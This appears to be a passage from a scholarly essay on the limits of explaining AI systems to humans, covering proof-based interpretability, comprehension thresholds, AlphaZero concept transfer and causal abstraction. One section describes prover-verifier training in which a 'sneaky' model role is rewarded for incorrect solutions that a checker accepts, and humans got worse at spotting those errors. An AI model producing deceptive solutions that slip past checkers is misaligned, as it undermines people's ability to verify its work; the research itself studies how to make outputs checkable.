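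| Proof strategy | Calculations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Use a cheaper simplification of the attention scores | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

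At one calculation per second, the first proof would take a person about 4.5 million years, the second about 13 months, and the third about 24 days. Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained, but they proved less. Among proofs of similar length, the accuracy bound was better when the simplification was more faithful, meaning that the model's attention scores were close to the simplified version.

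The link between short proofs and understanding is weaker than this may suggest. Gross and colleagues built the shorter proofs from their own analysis of the model, so some correlation was to be expected. The correlation also comes mostly from the large gaps between the first three rows. The fourth proof leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the third but is longer. They themselves call the correlation suggestive and say the proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

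Even so, proof length has an advantage over most other proxies, because it depends on the system's internal organisation. To prove that the stored table computes 20-bit parity, a checker has to examine all 1,048,576 cells, since an error in any cell would make the claim false. To prove the same of the running tally, the checker only has to show that each 1 flips the tally and each 0 leaves it unchanged. The two proofs differ enormously in length, although neither Kolmogorov complexity nor simulatability distinguishes the two machines. Proof length would lose this advantage if the checker could use the spot checks of the PCP theorem.

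### Noise and larger models

An impossibility theorem showing that no short proof establishes anything useful about a large model might be true for a reason unrelated to comprehension. A proof must allow for the worst case, so wherever the analysis is approximate, it must assume that the small errors combine in the most damaging way. Gross and colleagues found that these assumed errors could be orders of magnitude larger than the real ones, and sometimes reduced the accuracy they could prove to almost nothing. A person might understand the model well and still be unable to prove that its noise is harmless.

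Later tests on small networks support the link. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examines models that combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a solid. A more complete interpretation of these models than earlier ones led to shorter proofs of better bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) considers networks that add numbers on a clock face, and points out that an earlier description of one component relied on listing every input, which compresses nothing and gives no real insight.

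Such proofs are not yet feasible for larger models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe meant to replace writing each proof by hand. The recipe turns a crosscoder's description of a model into a proof. A crosscoder describes a model's internal states in all layers with one shared set of features. The paper applies part of the recipe to a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. This gave a meaningful bound for a single layer of one type but not for the whole model.

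The reason is again that errors can compound across layers. If each layer can magnify an existing error up to tenfold, the proof has to allow for a ten-billion-fold increase after ten layers, even if errors never actually grow that much.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, is looking for a weaker standard than proof. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, an explanation of a model amounts to an estimate of its average error derived from its mechanism. ARC published the collection partly because fully understanding even a few hundred parameters is not yet easy.

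### Training models to write checkable solutions

If people can't check what a model does, developers can train it to produce answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions became more accurate but harder to follow, and human checkers with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

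They then trained the model together with a much smaller one that acted as the checker. The large model earned rewards in a helpful role for correct solutions that the checker accepted, and in a sneaky role for incorrect solutions that it also accepted. The checker learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the process repeated over several rounds. The two roles correspond to completeness and soundness, which the training achieves only approximately.

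Human checkers were not part of the training, but as it went on they judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for accuracy, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. People got worse at spotting the errors in sneaky solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

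The legibility tax may be avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a form that a small checker could verify. The translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while a single model trained to do both was correct 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee note that the single model could not reason before writing its solution, which may account for part of its low score. They did not test whether people could check the translations.

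Kim and Lee call a translation faithful when it ends with the same answer as the solver's solution, and 99.8% of translations met this standard. The standard is much weaker than requiring a faithful account of how the solver reached its answer, since the translator may justify that answer with entirely different reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues make this distinction between legibility, which lets a person verify that a solution is correct, and explainability, which concerns the model's actual reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is correct.

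A theorem that confused explaining an answer with confirming that it is correct would fail for systems that make mistakes. If a calculator always adds one to the correct sum, that single fact explains all its answers completely. But no sound checker could confirm that any of these answers is correct, so the calculator would be inexplicable if "comprehensible" meant "lets a person confirm that the answer is right".

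## Where to set the limit, and for whom

Length, units held in mind, predictive accuracy and checking time all come in degrees, so a theorem that uses any of them needs a threshold for comprehension. Any exact threshold looks arbitrary, because if a person can comprehend an explanation of a million bits, adding one more bit will surely not make it incomprehensible. Philosophers and logicians have studied the same problem in asking which numbers and proofs are within human reach.

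### Wang's paradox

Dummett (1975), in *Wang's Paradox*, examines this argument:

- The number 0 is small.
- Adding one to a small number always gives another small number.
- So all numbers are small.

If "n is small" means that n grains of sand are too few to make a heap, or that people can in practice write down the numeral for n, then the premises look true but the conclusion is false. The same holds if it means that people can comprehend an explanation n bits long.

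Dummett shows that a contradiction follows even if we accept only proofs that people can take in. So strict finitists, who accept only the numbers and proofs that people can handle in practice, can't avoid it by objecting that nobody could take in a chain of a million inferences. Suppose nobody can take in a proof of 1,000,000 steps, but people can take in one of 999,900. Call n small if people can take in a proof of n + 100 steps. Then 999,900 is not small, because 999,900 + 100 is 1,000,000. But applying the second premise 999,900 times, starting from 0, proves that 999,900 is small, and by assumption people can take in that proof.

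Dummett also considers the view that people can make a vague word precise in many acceptable ways, which he calls sharpenings. A statement is then definitely true if it is true under every sharpening. On this view there is a last comprehensible length, but no particular length is definitely the last, because it varies between sharpenings. Dummett rejects this view because it makes vagueness seem easy to remove. He concludes that words people apply just by looking, such as "red", follow inconsistent rules, and that strict finitism is untenable. Magidor (2007) argues in *Strict Finitism Refuted?* that Dummett's case against strict finitism fails.

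We can prove an impossibility theorem for the most generous acceptable limit on the length of an explanation, without deciding which limit is right. If no explanation of up to a billion bits is faithful, then none of up to a million bits is either, so the theorem also holds for every stricter limit.

### Feasible numbers

In 1971 the logician Rohit Parikh kept the paradoxical premises and asked how much harm they do. Buss, in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, describes the result. Parikh took the usual axioms of arithmetic and added a predicate F, meaning "feasible", with the axioms

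F(0)

F(x) → F(x + 1), for every x

not F(θ)

where θ is some enormous number. He did not allow F in proofs by induction, which would make every number feasible at once. The theory is still inconsistent, because one can start at 0 and add one until reaching θ. But Parikh proved that if a proof in this theory is short enough compared with θ, and its conclusion doesn't mention F, then ordinary arithmetic can prove the same conclusion. So unless ordinary arithmetic is itself inconsistent, the theory has no short contradictions.

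*Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites* (2018) proposes interpreting vague words with nonstandard models of arithmetic, which contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. In such a model, "small" can apply to 0, and to n + 1 whenever it applies to n, yet still not apply to some numbers.

Parikh's protection depends on the size of θ. In the version Sazonov (1995) describes, θ is a tower of 2^1000 twos, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of only five twos already has 19,729 digits.

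Thresholds for human comprehension are far smaller, and at that size the derivation of a contradiction fits on a page. Let θ be 2^39, or about 550 billion, which is more bits than anyone could read in eighty years. A number n is a safe jump if adding it to any feasible number gives another feasible number. The second axiom makes 1 a safe jump. If n is a safe jump, so is 2n, because one can add n twice. After 39 doublings, 2^39 is a safe jump, and jumping from 0 shows that it is feasible, which contradicts the third axiom. A proof about people therefore can't assume both a threshold of human size and the principle that one more bit never matters, so it has to give up the principle and choose a number.

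### A wide margin

The limit can be set so generously that its exact value doesn't matter. Lipton accepts that a "reasonable" time for running a model by hand is subjective, but thinks the ambiguity can span only a few orders of magnitude because human capacity is so limited. In Michie's example of perfect chess, the gap between the task and human capacity is much larger than that. His table of best moves takes up at least 10^45 bits, while a person reading day and night for eighty years would get through about 3 × 10^11 bits. Even if a person could read a billion times more than this, the table would still be too long to read in a lifetime.

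The corrected form of Rao's theorem has a thin margin at 40 input bits. For a typical function of that size, an explanation that is right on three quarters of the inputs would take about fifty years to read without a break, which is slightly too long for a person who also needs sleep. At 50 input bits it would take about 50,000 years, so the exact reading speed no longer matters. Because the bound grows this fast, a slightly larger system is enough to give a wide margin.

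The limit is harder to set for trained networks. A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights would take fourteen years to read, so its weights exceed a limit of one year but not a limit of a lifetime. A trillion 16-bit weights would take 4,000 years, well beyond either limit. But the theorem requires the shortest faithful explanation to exceed the limit, and nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the length of that explanation for a trained language model.

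A higher threshold also lets in more useless objects. Any length limit high enough to cover what experts study over years also admits the million-bit script that trains a network by self-play, so the limit on steps has to exclude that script.

### A growth rate in place of a number

Computer scientists often avoid thresholds by asking how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. Gorbow and Linnebo (2026), in *Feasible constructivism*, use this approach to answer Dummett. They count a construction as possible in practice if a computer can carry it out in polynomial time. One more step then makes no difference, since a polynomial plus one is still a polynomial. But no paradox follows, because adding steps one at a time never turns a polynomial into an exponential.

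Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, apply the same standard to explanation. They list nine questions a user might ask about a yes-or-no classifier, such as which features are enough to guarantee its verdict, which small change would reverse it, and how many inputs get a "yes". The classifier in their running example recognises common hollyhocks from four features. If a plant has all four, its deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves are enough to guarantee a "yes", whatever its flowers and stem are like.

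In their terms, a family of classifiers is more intelligible if polynomial-time algorithms can answer more of these questions. Such algorithms exist for all nine questions for decision trees. They exist for none of the questions for six other families, including random forests and two types of neural network, unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve).

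The proof turns logic puzzles into classifiers. Each puzzle is a list of conditions, and its network has one hidden unit for each condition and an output unit that gives "yes" only when all the conditions hold. Counting the inputs that get a "yes" shows whether the puzzle has a solution, which no known method can determine quickly for every puzzle.

These results concern families of models with no limit on size, so they don't apply to any single model. Audemard and colleagues also write their hollyhock classifier as a neural network. The network belongs to a family for which none of the nine questions is tractable, but it has only 16 possible inputs, so a person could answer all nine by hand.

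A decision tree for 20-bit parity must test every bit on every path, so it has 1,048,576 leaves and is the parity table in another form. It still belongs to the most intelligible family, because the time allowed to answer each question grows with the size of the tree.

A neural network can compute the same function with only 20 hidden units. One unit switches on if the input contains at least one 1, the next if it contains at least two, and so on up to 20. The output unit alternately adds and subtracts these units' values, which gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. Most people could follow this in a few minutes, even though neural networks are one of the least intelligible families of models. Sokol and Vogt (2023) point out in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* that a decision tree is transparent at any size but interpretable only when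 it is small.

Growth rates don't apply to one fixed human either. Nobody could carry out an algorithm that takes 10^30 × n steps for any n, though it is polynomial, but a person could carry out an exponential one that takes 2^(n/1,000) steps when n is 10,000, because it then needs only about a thousand steps. Gorbow and Linnebo see it as an advantage of their approach that it doesn't depend on a particular agent, and object that strict finitism depends on "parochial facts" about what kind of creatures we are. But a theorem about human comprehension is about those facts. Applying a growth rate to a particular model means working out the number of steps for that model and comparing it with what a person can do, so the threshold is still needed.

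### Comparing two explanations

A theorem could also avoid a cut-off by stating only that one thing is harder to explain than another. Dummett's diagnosis gives this some support, because he finds inconsistency in words like "red" but not in comparisons like "not visibly different from". He imagines a clock hand that moves 6 minutes of arc every second, and an observer who can't detect a movement of less than 24 minutes of arc. After one, two or three seconds the hand seems to be where it started, and after four it has visibly moved. Each comparison has a definite answer, although no position looks different from the next.

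The clock example also applies to experiments. Suppose experimenters lengthen an explanation little by little and find no significant difference in test scores between any version and the next. The last version could still be much harder than the first. Experimenters should therefore compare measured scores or times, rather than treat "no significant difference" as "equally easy".

Let c(e) be the cost of an explanation e, such as the time it takes to learn. A comparative theorem about two systems M and M′ would then say

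min { c(e) : e in F(M) } > min { c(e) : e in F(M′) }

or in words, even the easiest faithful explanation of M is harder than the easiest one of M′. Such a theorem can depend on how the systems work inside. The lengths of ordinary proofs already do, since they distinguish the two parity machines. The price is that a comparison can't show that anything is beyond human comprehension. It also depends on the proxy. The brute-force chess program is far shorter than the table of best moves and far slower to use, so neither is simply easier.

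Dummett mentions a way to turn comparisons into a consistent yes-or-no standard. If everyone carried a colour chart, "red" could mean "not visibly different from some shade in this part of the chart". Similarly, one could call an explanation comprehensible if a trained mathematician can learn it at least as quickly as Feit and Thompson's 250-page proof. People have learned that proof, so the standard can safely be used to show that an explanation is comprehensible. An impossibility theorem instead needs an example that nobody could ever learn, and a reason to think that anything harder is also impossible to learn.

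### Whose comprehension counts

Any threshold or comparison also has to be defined for a particular person. Sokol and Vogt say that observers differ on whether a model is comprehensible, and recommend asking "Explainable to whom and in what situation?" They cite a finding that people shown a drawing of a decision tree tend to pick the feature at the top as the most important, which it may not be.

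U(p, e) means that person p can comprehend explanation e. The claim that nobody can explain a system M to people has at least three readings, which differ in their quantifiers ("every" and "some") and the order of those quantifiers.

| Claim about M | In words | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| For every e in F(M) there is a p such that not U(p, e) | Every faithful explanation is too hard for someone | One faithful explanation that everyone comprehends |
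| There is a p such that for every e in F(M), not U(p, e) | Someone can't comprehend any faithful explanation | A suitable faithful explanation for each person |
| For every e in F(M) and every p, not U(p, e) | Nobody can comprehend any faithful explanation | One person who comprehends one faithful explanation |

If the population includes newborn babies, the claims that every explanation is too hard for someone and that someone can't comprehend any explanation are both trivially true of every system, even one that always outputs zero. If the population consists of adults who read only English and adults who read only Japanese, and the system's only explanations are a clear manual in each language, the first claim is still true, because each manual is too hard for the people who can't read its language. But the second is false, because everyone can comprehend one of the manuals.

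Whose limit to use depends on the purpose. Someone denied a loan on the basis of a bank's model gains little from knowing that a specialist understands the model, so a law about explanations may reasonably set its limit by what ordinary users can comprehend. But a theorem based on that limit doesn't apply to specialists. To conclude that an AI system is incomprehensible to humanity, we have to show that nobody can comprehend any faithful explanation of it, so the limit must cover the best experts after as many years of study as they can manage.

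Every part of a system may have someone on a team who understands it, even if no single person understands every part. A thousand people could read a trillion weights in four years, but each would know only a billion of them and might have no idea how these affect the rest. Even if joint reading counted as comprehension, some objects would still be too large. The world's population, reading day and night for eighty years, would get through about 3 × 10^21 bits, far fewer than Michie's chess table contains.

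Working over generations makes it easier to find an explanation, but it doesn't increase how much one person can learn. Earlier generations can find a shorter explanation or a better notation, as mathematicians have often done, but every newcomer still has to learn the result from the beginning, within one lifetime.

The impossibility claim can become trivially false if a person may use any tool while answering questions about a model, because they can run the model and read its output. Under a more informative rule, an AI may write and teach the explanation, but the person must answer the questions without the AI.

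### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment of this sort at Google DeepMind. The researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. The Lichess article *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

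The network represents a position internally as a long list of numbers, and the method looks for directions in the space of such lists that correspond to concepts. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says the method uses convex optimization, a type of calculation whose best answer computers can reliably find. Schut and colleagues then kept only concepts that were new compared with human play and that another AI could learn from examples.

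The grandmasters learned the concept from example positions, without a verbal definition. They solved one set of positions before the lessons and a new set afterwards, and all four did better on the new set.

This is a small result, though the participants were highly expert. If each grandmaster had been equally likely to get better or worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. Some of the gain could also come from practice with unusual positions. Because the filter selected concepts for being teachable, the experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's new concepts, but not that they can learn most of them. Better moves also aren't evidence of a causal explanation, since nobody asked the grandmasters to predict the effect of changing the network's internal numbers.

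Still, the experiment counts against any premise that limits comprehension to the concepts people already have. Some of these concepts might have tested as inside H after the lessons, although a test beforehand would have put them all outside it.

The same caution applies to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), which studies a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. The paper detects human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper layers, whose representations it calls alien. This shows that familiar concepts are harder to find in the deeper layers, but not whether people could learn the unfamiliar ones.

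### The case against any fixed limit

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien concept" in a stronger sense, for a concept that matters to a model's computation but nobody can effectively translate into human terms. Their strong principle of explanatory optimism says that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence whose implicit knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak principle says only that humans can understand most of the important behaviour. They consider the weak principle essential to their field, because researchers can't explain networks to people if most of what matters in them is incomprehensible.

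Ayonrinde and Jaburi trace the idea to the physicist David Deutsch, who compares explanation with computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch's explanatory universality is the claim that some intelligences can understand whatever others of their class can explain.

The best argument for including humans starts from the fact that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any finite computation, one simple step at a time. A machine's advantages would then be speed and memory, which are differences of degree. People can make up for limited memory with writing, and for limited speed with time and better explanations. They can also learn new concepts and treat each as a single unit, which shortens every later explanation that uses it. On this view, a threshold in bits or steps only describes what people can manage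 with their present notation and tools, and a theorem based on it will become outdated.

I think the argument is weakest where it moves from computing to understanding. A clerk who carries out a chess program by hand will make all its moves, but may have no idea why they are good. Universality in computing guarantees that the clerk can get the right output, but not that any description of the program would make sense of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that their principles are true, and leave both the proof and the definition of an explanatory complexity class to future work. Whether the strong principle is true depends on that definition. It is trivially true if the class contains only what humans can understand, and may well be false if the class contains every possible intelligence.

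### A finite lifetime

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's optimism allows people "sufficient time", along with memory devices and other cognitive tools. Two claims about time are easy to confuse:

- For every system M, there is a time T in which a person could come to understand M.
- There is a time T in which a person could come to understand any system M.

Even if universality is right, it supports only the claim that humans could understand any system given enough time. If that time, T, has to fit within a human life, some systems may be out of reach even though they are comprehensible in principle.

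A lifetime is a real limit on what a person can comprehend, whatever notation people invent. There are far more yes-or-no functions of 40 bits than texts that a person could read in eighty years, so nearly all of these functions have no exact description that a person could read in that time.

To be fair, the limit in a theorem should cover everything a person has to read from a common starting point, such as an ordinary school education. Otherwise, an optimist could get around it for any one function by inventing a language with a one-word name for that function, even though the reader would also have to spend time learning what the word means.

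The counting argument doesn't refute explanatory optimism, because the principles concern intelligences with explanatory knowledge, and typical functions have none. The principles are also limited to what is important. A list of random telephone numbers for ten billion people would take more than a lifetime to read, but one sentence about looking up names covers everything important about how a system that stores the list works. Nobody knows how much of what a language model has learned can be described that briefly, and how much is arbitrary detail like the telephone numbers.

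## Putting the limits into a theorem about transformers

A theorem about explaining a particular transformer must specify the model, the interventions, the permitted error, the language of the explanations and the limit on comprehension. A poor choice of any one can make the theorem empty, even if the other four are sensible.

### A candidate statement

Let M be a transformer, x an input, and i an intervention, such as setting one activation in layer 10 to zero. (Activations are the numbers a network computes as it runs, whereas its weights stay the same.) Write M(x, i) for the token that M then makes most probable, and e(x, i) for the token that a reader predicts by applying explanation e. Experimenters draw pairs of x and i from a distribution D, which includes cases where i changes nothing. The candidate theorem is:

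For every explanation e in the language L with |e| ≤ b and steps(e) ≤ t,

Pr[e(x, i) ≠ M(x, i)] > ε

In words, every explanation that is at most b bits long and gives each prediction within t steps is wrong more often than the tolerance ε allows. For a claim about all humans, b and t must be large enough to cover what the most capable experts can handle.

Suppose M has a billion weights of 16 bits each, or 16 billion bits. At the reading speed used earlier, some possible values of b are:

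| Length limit | Bits | Share of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One page of 300 words | 12,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| A book of 300 pages | 3.6 million | 1 in 4,400 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) of reading | 920 million | 1 in 17 |
| A year of reading day and night | 4 billion | 1 in 4 |

### Changing one choice at a time

With a limit of one page, the statement is true even of systems that people understand fully. A page has room for about 360 random ten-digit telephone numbers. If M only looks up a thousand such numbers, no page can reproduce its answers with a small error.

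Setting the limit at a year of reading day and night causes the opposite problem. Engineers often round weights to about four bits to save memory, usually with little effect on the outputs. A list of a billion four-bit weights barely fits into a year of reading, and it predicts most outputs and most effects of interventions. With a limit on length alone, the statement is therefore trivially false for any model that such rounding barely affects. A limit on steps excludes the list, because calculating one token by hand takes 63 years. But if both limits are a lifetime, a person could read the exact weights in four years and still have time to calculate one token.

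Whether the statement is true also depends on the model. If all the weights are zero, one line explains M and the statement is false, as it should be. If M is the random network described earlier, its twenty lines of code fit on the page, and again only the step limit rules them out as an explanation.

If D contains no interventions that change anything, the statement is only about behaviour and doesn't distinguish the two parity machines. The statement also fails if nearly all the interventions leave M's output unchanged. If 99% of them do, and the reader can see M's ordinary output, the explanation "it never changes" is wrong only 1% of the time. A better D would have as many interventions that change the output as ones that don't.

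At the other extreme, the test could require an explanation to give the exact effect of every possible change to the activations on the next ones. Setting one activation to 1 and the rest to 0, just before the network multiplies them by its weights, reveals every weight that applies to that activation. An exact explanation must then contain all the weights, including final digits that make no practical difference. There are 2^(16 billion) ways to set the weights and only about 2^(4 billion) texts that fit into a year's reading, so nearly all settings have no exact explanation that a person could read in a year. This is weak evidence about trained models, because training doesn't pick weights at random.

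If the output is yes or no, the tolerance must be below 50%. Either "always yes" or "always no" is right at least half the time, so a tolerance of 50% would make the statement false for every model.

The language L needs exact rules because two readers of an English text may predict different tokens, which leaves e(x, i) without a definite value. The statement is trivially true of every model with a billion weights, even one whose weights are all zero, if L contains only complete lists of weights, and trivially false if L has a single word for M's entire computation.

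Moderate choices avoid all these failures. For example, one could allow a working year of reading, a day of calculation per prediction and an error of 10%, and use a balanced set of interventions and a language of ordinary mathematics. Nobody knows whether the statement is then true of any trained language model.

### Matching the explanation to the network

The candidate statement assumes that interventions act directly on M's activations. But people explain networks in terms of other variables, such as a running tally, and they can't test such an explanation until someone specifies which activations hold the tally. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives a standard definition of a matching between a network's variables and those in an explanation. The matching divides the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable in the explanation and one for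 leftovers. Each group except the leftovers has a rule that turns its values into a value of the matching variable.

The usual test of an explanation swaps values between two runs. Suppose a network computes the parity of four bits, and the explanation is that it keeps a running parity. On the input 0110, the running parity after two bits is 1 and the final output is 0. On 1100, the running parity after two bits is 0. If we copy this 0 into the first run, the output should change to 1, because the remaining bits are 1 and 0. Experimenters make the same swap in the activations matched to the running parity and check whether the network outputs 1. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the explanation's prediction.

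*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that this test assumes that different variables occupy separate activations, which may not be true of real networks. Researchers therefore often transform each layer's activations first, for example by rotating them, and look for separate variables in the result.

A matching that is too strict makes the theorem depend on an arbitrary choice in how the network is written down. Suppose a network holds the tally in a single activation, and an engineer rotates that layer's activations and builds the reverse rotation into the next layer. The outputs don't change, but the tally is spread over the whole layer. Under a theorem that allows only one activation per variable, the tally would count as a faithful explanation of the original network but not of the rotated one.

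### What happens when any matching is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the opposite choice is worse. They place no limit on the transformation except that it must be reversible and treat each layer separately. Almost any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of almost any network that performs the task. (A causal abstraction is a simpler description that responds to interventions in the same way as the network.) The theorem has five assumptions:

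- There are at most countably many inputs, as with written text.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The parity example shows roughly why this works. Because each state belongs to only one input, the transformation can identify the input, calculate the tally itself, and write the tally in one place and a code for the input in another. Swapping in a different tally produces a combination that no input ever produces. The transformation can map this combination back to any state, including one that leads to the output the tally explanation predicts. The prediction can therefore hold even if the network keeps no tally, because the transformation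 calculates it.

The theorem covers only interventions that use values the network or algorithm can produce. Sutter and colleagues accept that the assumption about outputs may fail in theory, but they think it usually holds in practice. They show that, ignoring rounding, the assumption about lost information almost surely holds for transformers with random weights.

They also tested whether a computer can find such transformations. In one task, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to determine whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" matched the answer to "are the last two equal?" With linear transformations, the accuracy of two explanations based on these comparisons dropped sharply in the third layer. With non-linear transformations, it was nearly perfect in every layer. One of these explanations scored over 80% even on networks with random, untrained weights.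 However, a third explanation, that the network first copies one of the lists, stayed at about 50%, which the researchers attribute to transformations that were too small.

The other task used language models from the Pythia family, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. A sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and then describes Kristi giving something to someone, and the model has to name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the larger models learned the task, yet non-linear transformations matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because the untrained models don't solve the task.

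Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in such analyses. Testing generalisation is a useful check on a transformation learned from examples, but it doesn't help an impossibility theorem, which has to rule out every matching that exists, including perfect ones that nobody could learn.

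Without a limit on how an algorithm may be matched to the network, causal faithfulness requires hardly more than agreement on outputs. The impossibility claim is then trivially false whenever the task has a short algorithm that a person can follow, regardless of how the network performs the task.

### A limit on the matching

Allowing only linear transformations avoids this theorem but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear transformations can also link causally unrelated features so that together they behave like a variable in the explanation. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

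*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes three other precautions: keeping the groups separate, penalising matchings that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem but don't remove it. The paper leaves open which valid abstractions are also good explanations.

A limit on the size of the matching is more direct. Suppose the billion-weight model has 16 layers, with 2,048 activations per token in each. A complete linear transformation of one layer has 2,048² numbers, or about 67 million bits, and all 16 take about 1.07 billion bits. That is slightly more than a person could read in a working year. Locating a single variable requires only a direction in one layer, which is 2,048 numbers, or about 33,000 bits.

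Even that is nearly three pages. If the matching counted towards a one-page limit, the theorem would exclude almost every variable that is spread over a layer. A short recipe for finding the direction would fit on the page, but a person would have to run the network many times to carry it out. It seems fairer to let software apply the matching and give it a separate limit of c bits. The theorem then becomes:

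For every explanation e with |e| ≤ b and steps(e) ≤ t, and every linear matching m with |m| ≤ c,

Pr[e(x, i) ≠ M(x, i)] > ε

Here i changes one of the explanation's variables, and m translates the change into M's activations. As with the limit on comprehension, c should be large enough to allow every legitimate matching but too small to allow one that solves the task by itself. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a transformation's complexity against its accuracy, so any value of c must be justified separately.

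The theorem must also specify which parts of M the explanation has to cover. Otherwise, an explanation whose only variable is the final answer, matched to the last layer, would pass every swap without explaining how M computes that answer.

### Three kinds of concept

All these numbers are hard to defend, but a theorem may be able to do without them. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) gets a result from the structure of the problem instead. It approximates a yes-or-no classification with decision trees whose questions come from a fixed list of simple concepts. A tree's complexity is its depth, the largest number of questions it uses to classify any input.

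They prove that exactly one of three cases holds for each classification and list of questions, provided the list has finite VC dimension (a technical limit). The table illustrates the cases with points in a plane, which the tree has to classify as inside or outside a disk.

| What trees can achieve | Questions about the disk | Depth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Some error always remains | Is the point to the left of this vertical line? | No depth is enough |
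| Any accuracy, but with no general bound on depth | Is the point on this side of this line, at any angle? | Grows without limit as the data crowd around the edge |
| Any accuracy at one fixed depth | The same, but no data fall in a narrow ring around the disk | At most 4, if the ring's width is a tenth of the disk's radius |

The 4 comes from fitting an octagon inside the ring. Two questions find which quarter of the plane the point is in, and two more check the octagon's two sides in that quarter. A depth of 4 is enough for every data distribution and every level of accuracy.

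Surprisingly, there is nothing in between, such as a depth that must rise slowly as the permitted error falls. The proof has two cases. In the first, there is some depth at which every dataset has a tree that beats guessing by a fixed margin. A majority vote among a fixed number of such trees then gives a deeper tree that can reach any accuracy, and its depth doesn't depend on the data. In the second, for every depth there are data on which all trees of that depth do little better than guessing. For richer lists of questions, Bressan and colleagues prove only that the depth grows at most logarithmically as the error falls, and leave open whether a constant depth is enough.

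For classifications with no general bound on depth, however many questions a person can follow, there are data on which every tree within that limit is wrong nearly half the time. This impossibility result depends on the shape of the classification, since the same list of questions works well for a disk with a gap around it.

However, a language model with a fixed maximum input length has only finitely many possible inputs. A thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072 amount to 17,000 bits, so a decision tree that tests one bit at a time can compute any yes-or-no function of them with a depth of at most 17,000. At one per second, a person could answer 17,000 questions in about five hours, but the tree might have 2^17,000 end points, far too many to write down.

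Bressan and colleagues extend the result to other measures of complexity, including circuit size. A measure qualifies if it assigns zero to the simple concepts, if joining two expressions with "and" or "or" adds at most one to the sum of their complexities, and if applying "not" to an expression adds at most one to its complexity. They note that a measure that is always zero qualifies but gives no interesting result. Someone still has to choose a measure that is relevant to people.

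### Information without a reader

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, define a useful explanation without measuring people. They consider explanations of a single decision, such as a bank model's refusal of a loan, and start with the set of functions the model might be computing. The decision itself rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set that remains. This complexity measures how well the best function in a set can fit labels chosen by coin tosses.

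An explanation might give the gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes with each of the applicant's details. If the model is known to be linear, the score and the gradient determine it completely. But if it could be any differentiable function with bounded values, the gradient is uninformative, because a function that fits random labels can bend sharply in a tiny region around this applicant to get the required gradient and still fit all the other labels.

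Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other popular methods. SHAP, which divides credit for a decision among the features, is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but can be informative if the depth is limited. Showing how an application could be changed so that the bank would accept it is uninformative for very large sets of functions. A guarantee that no smaller change would reverse the decision is informative even for those sets, because it describes a whole region of possible applications.

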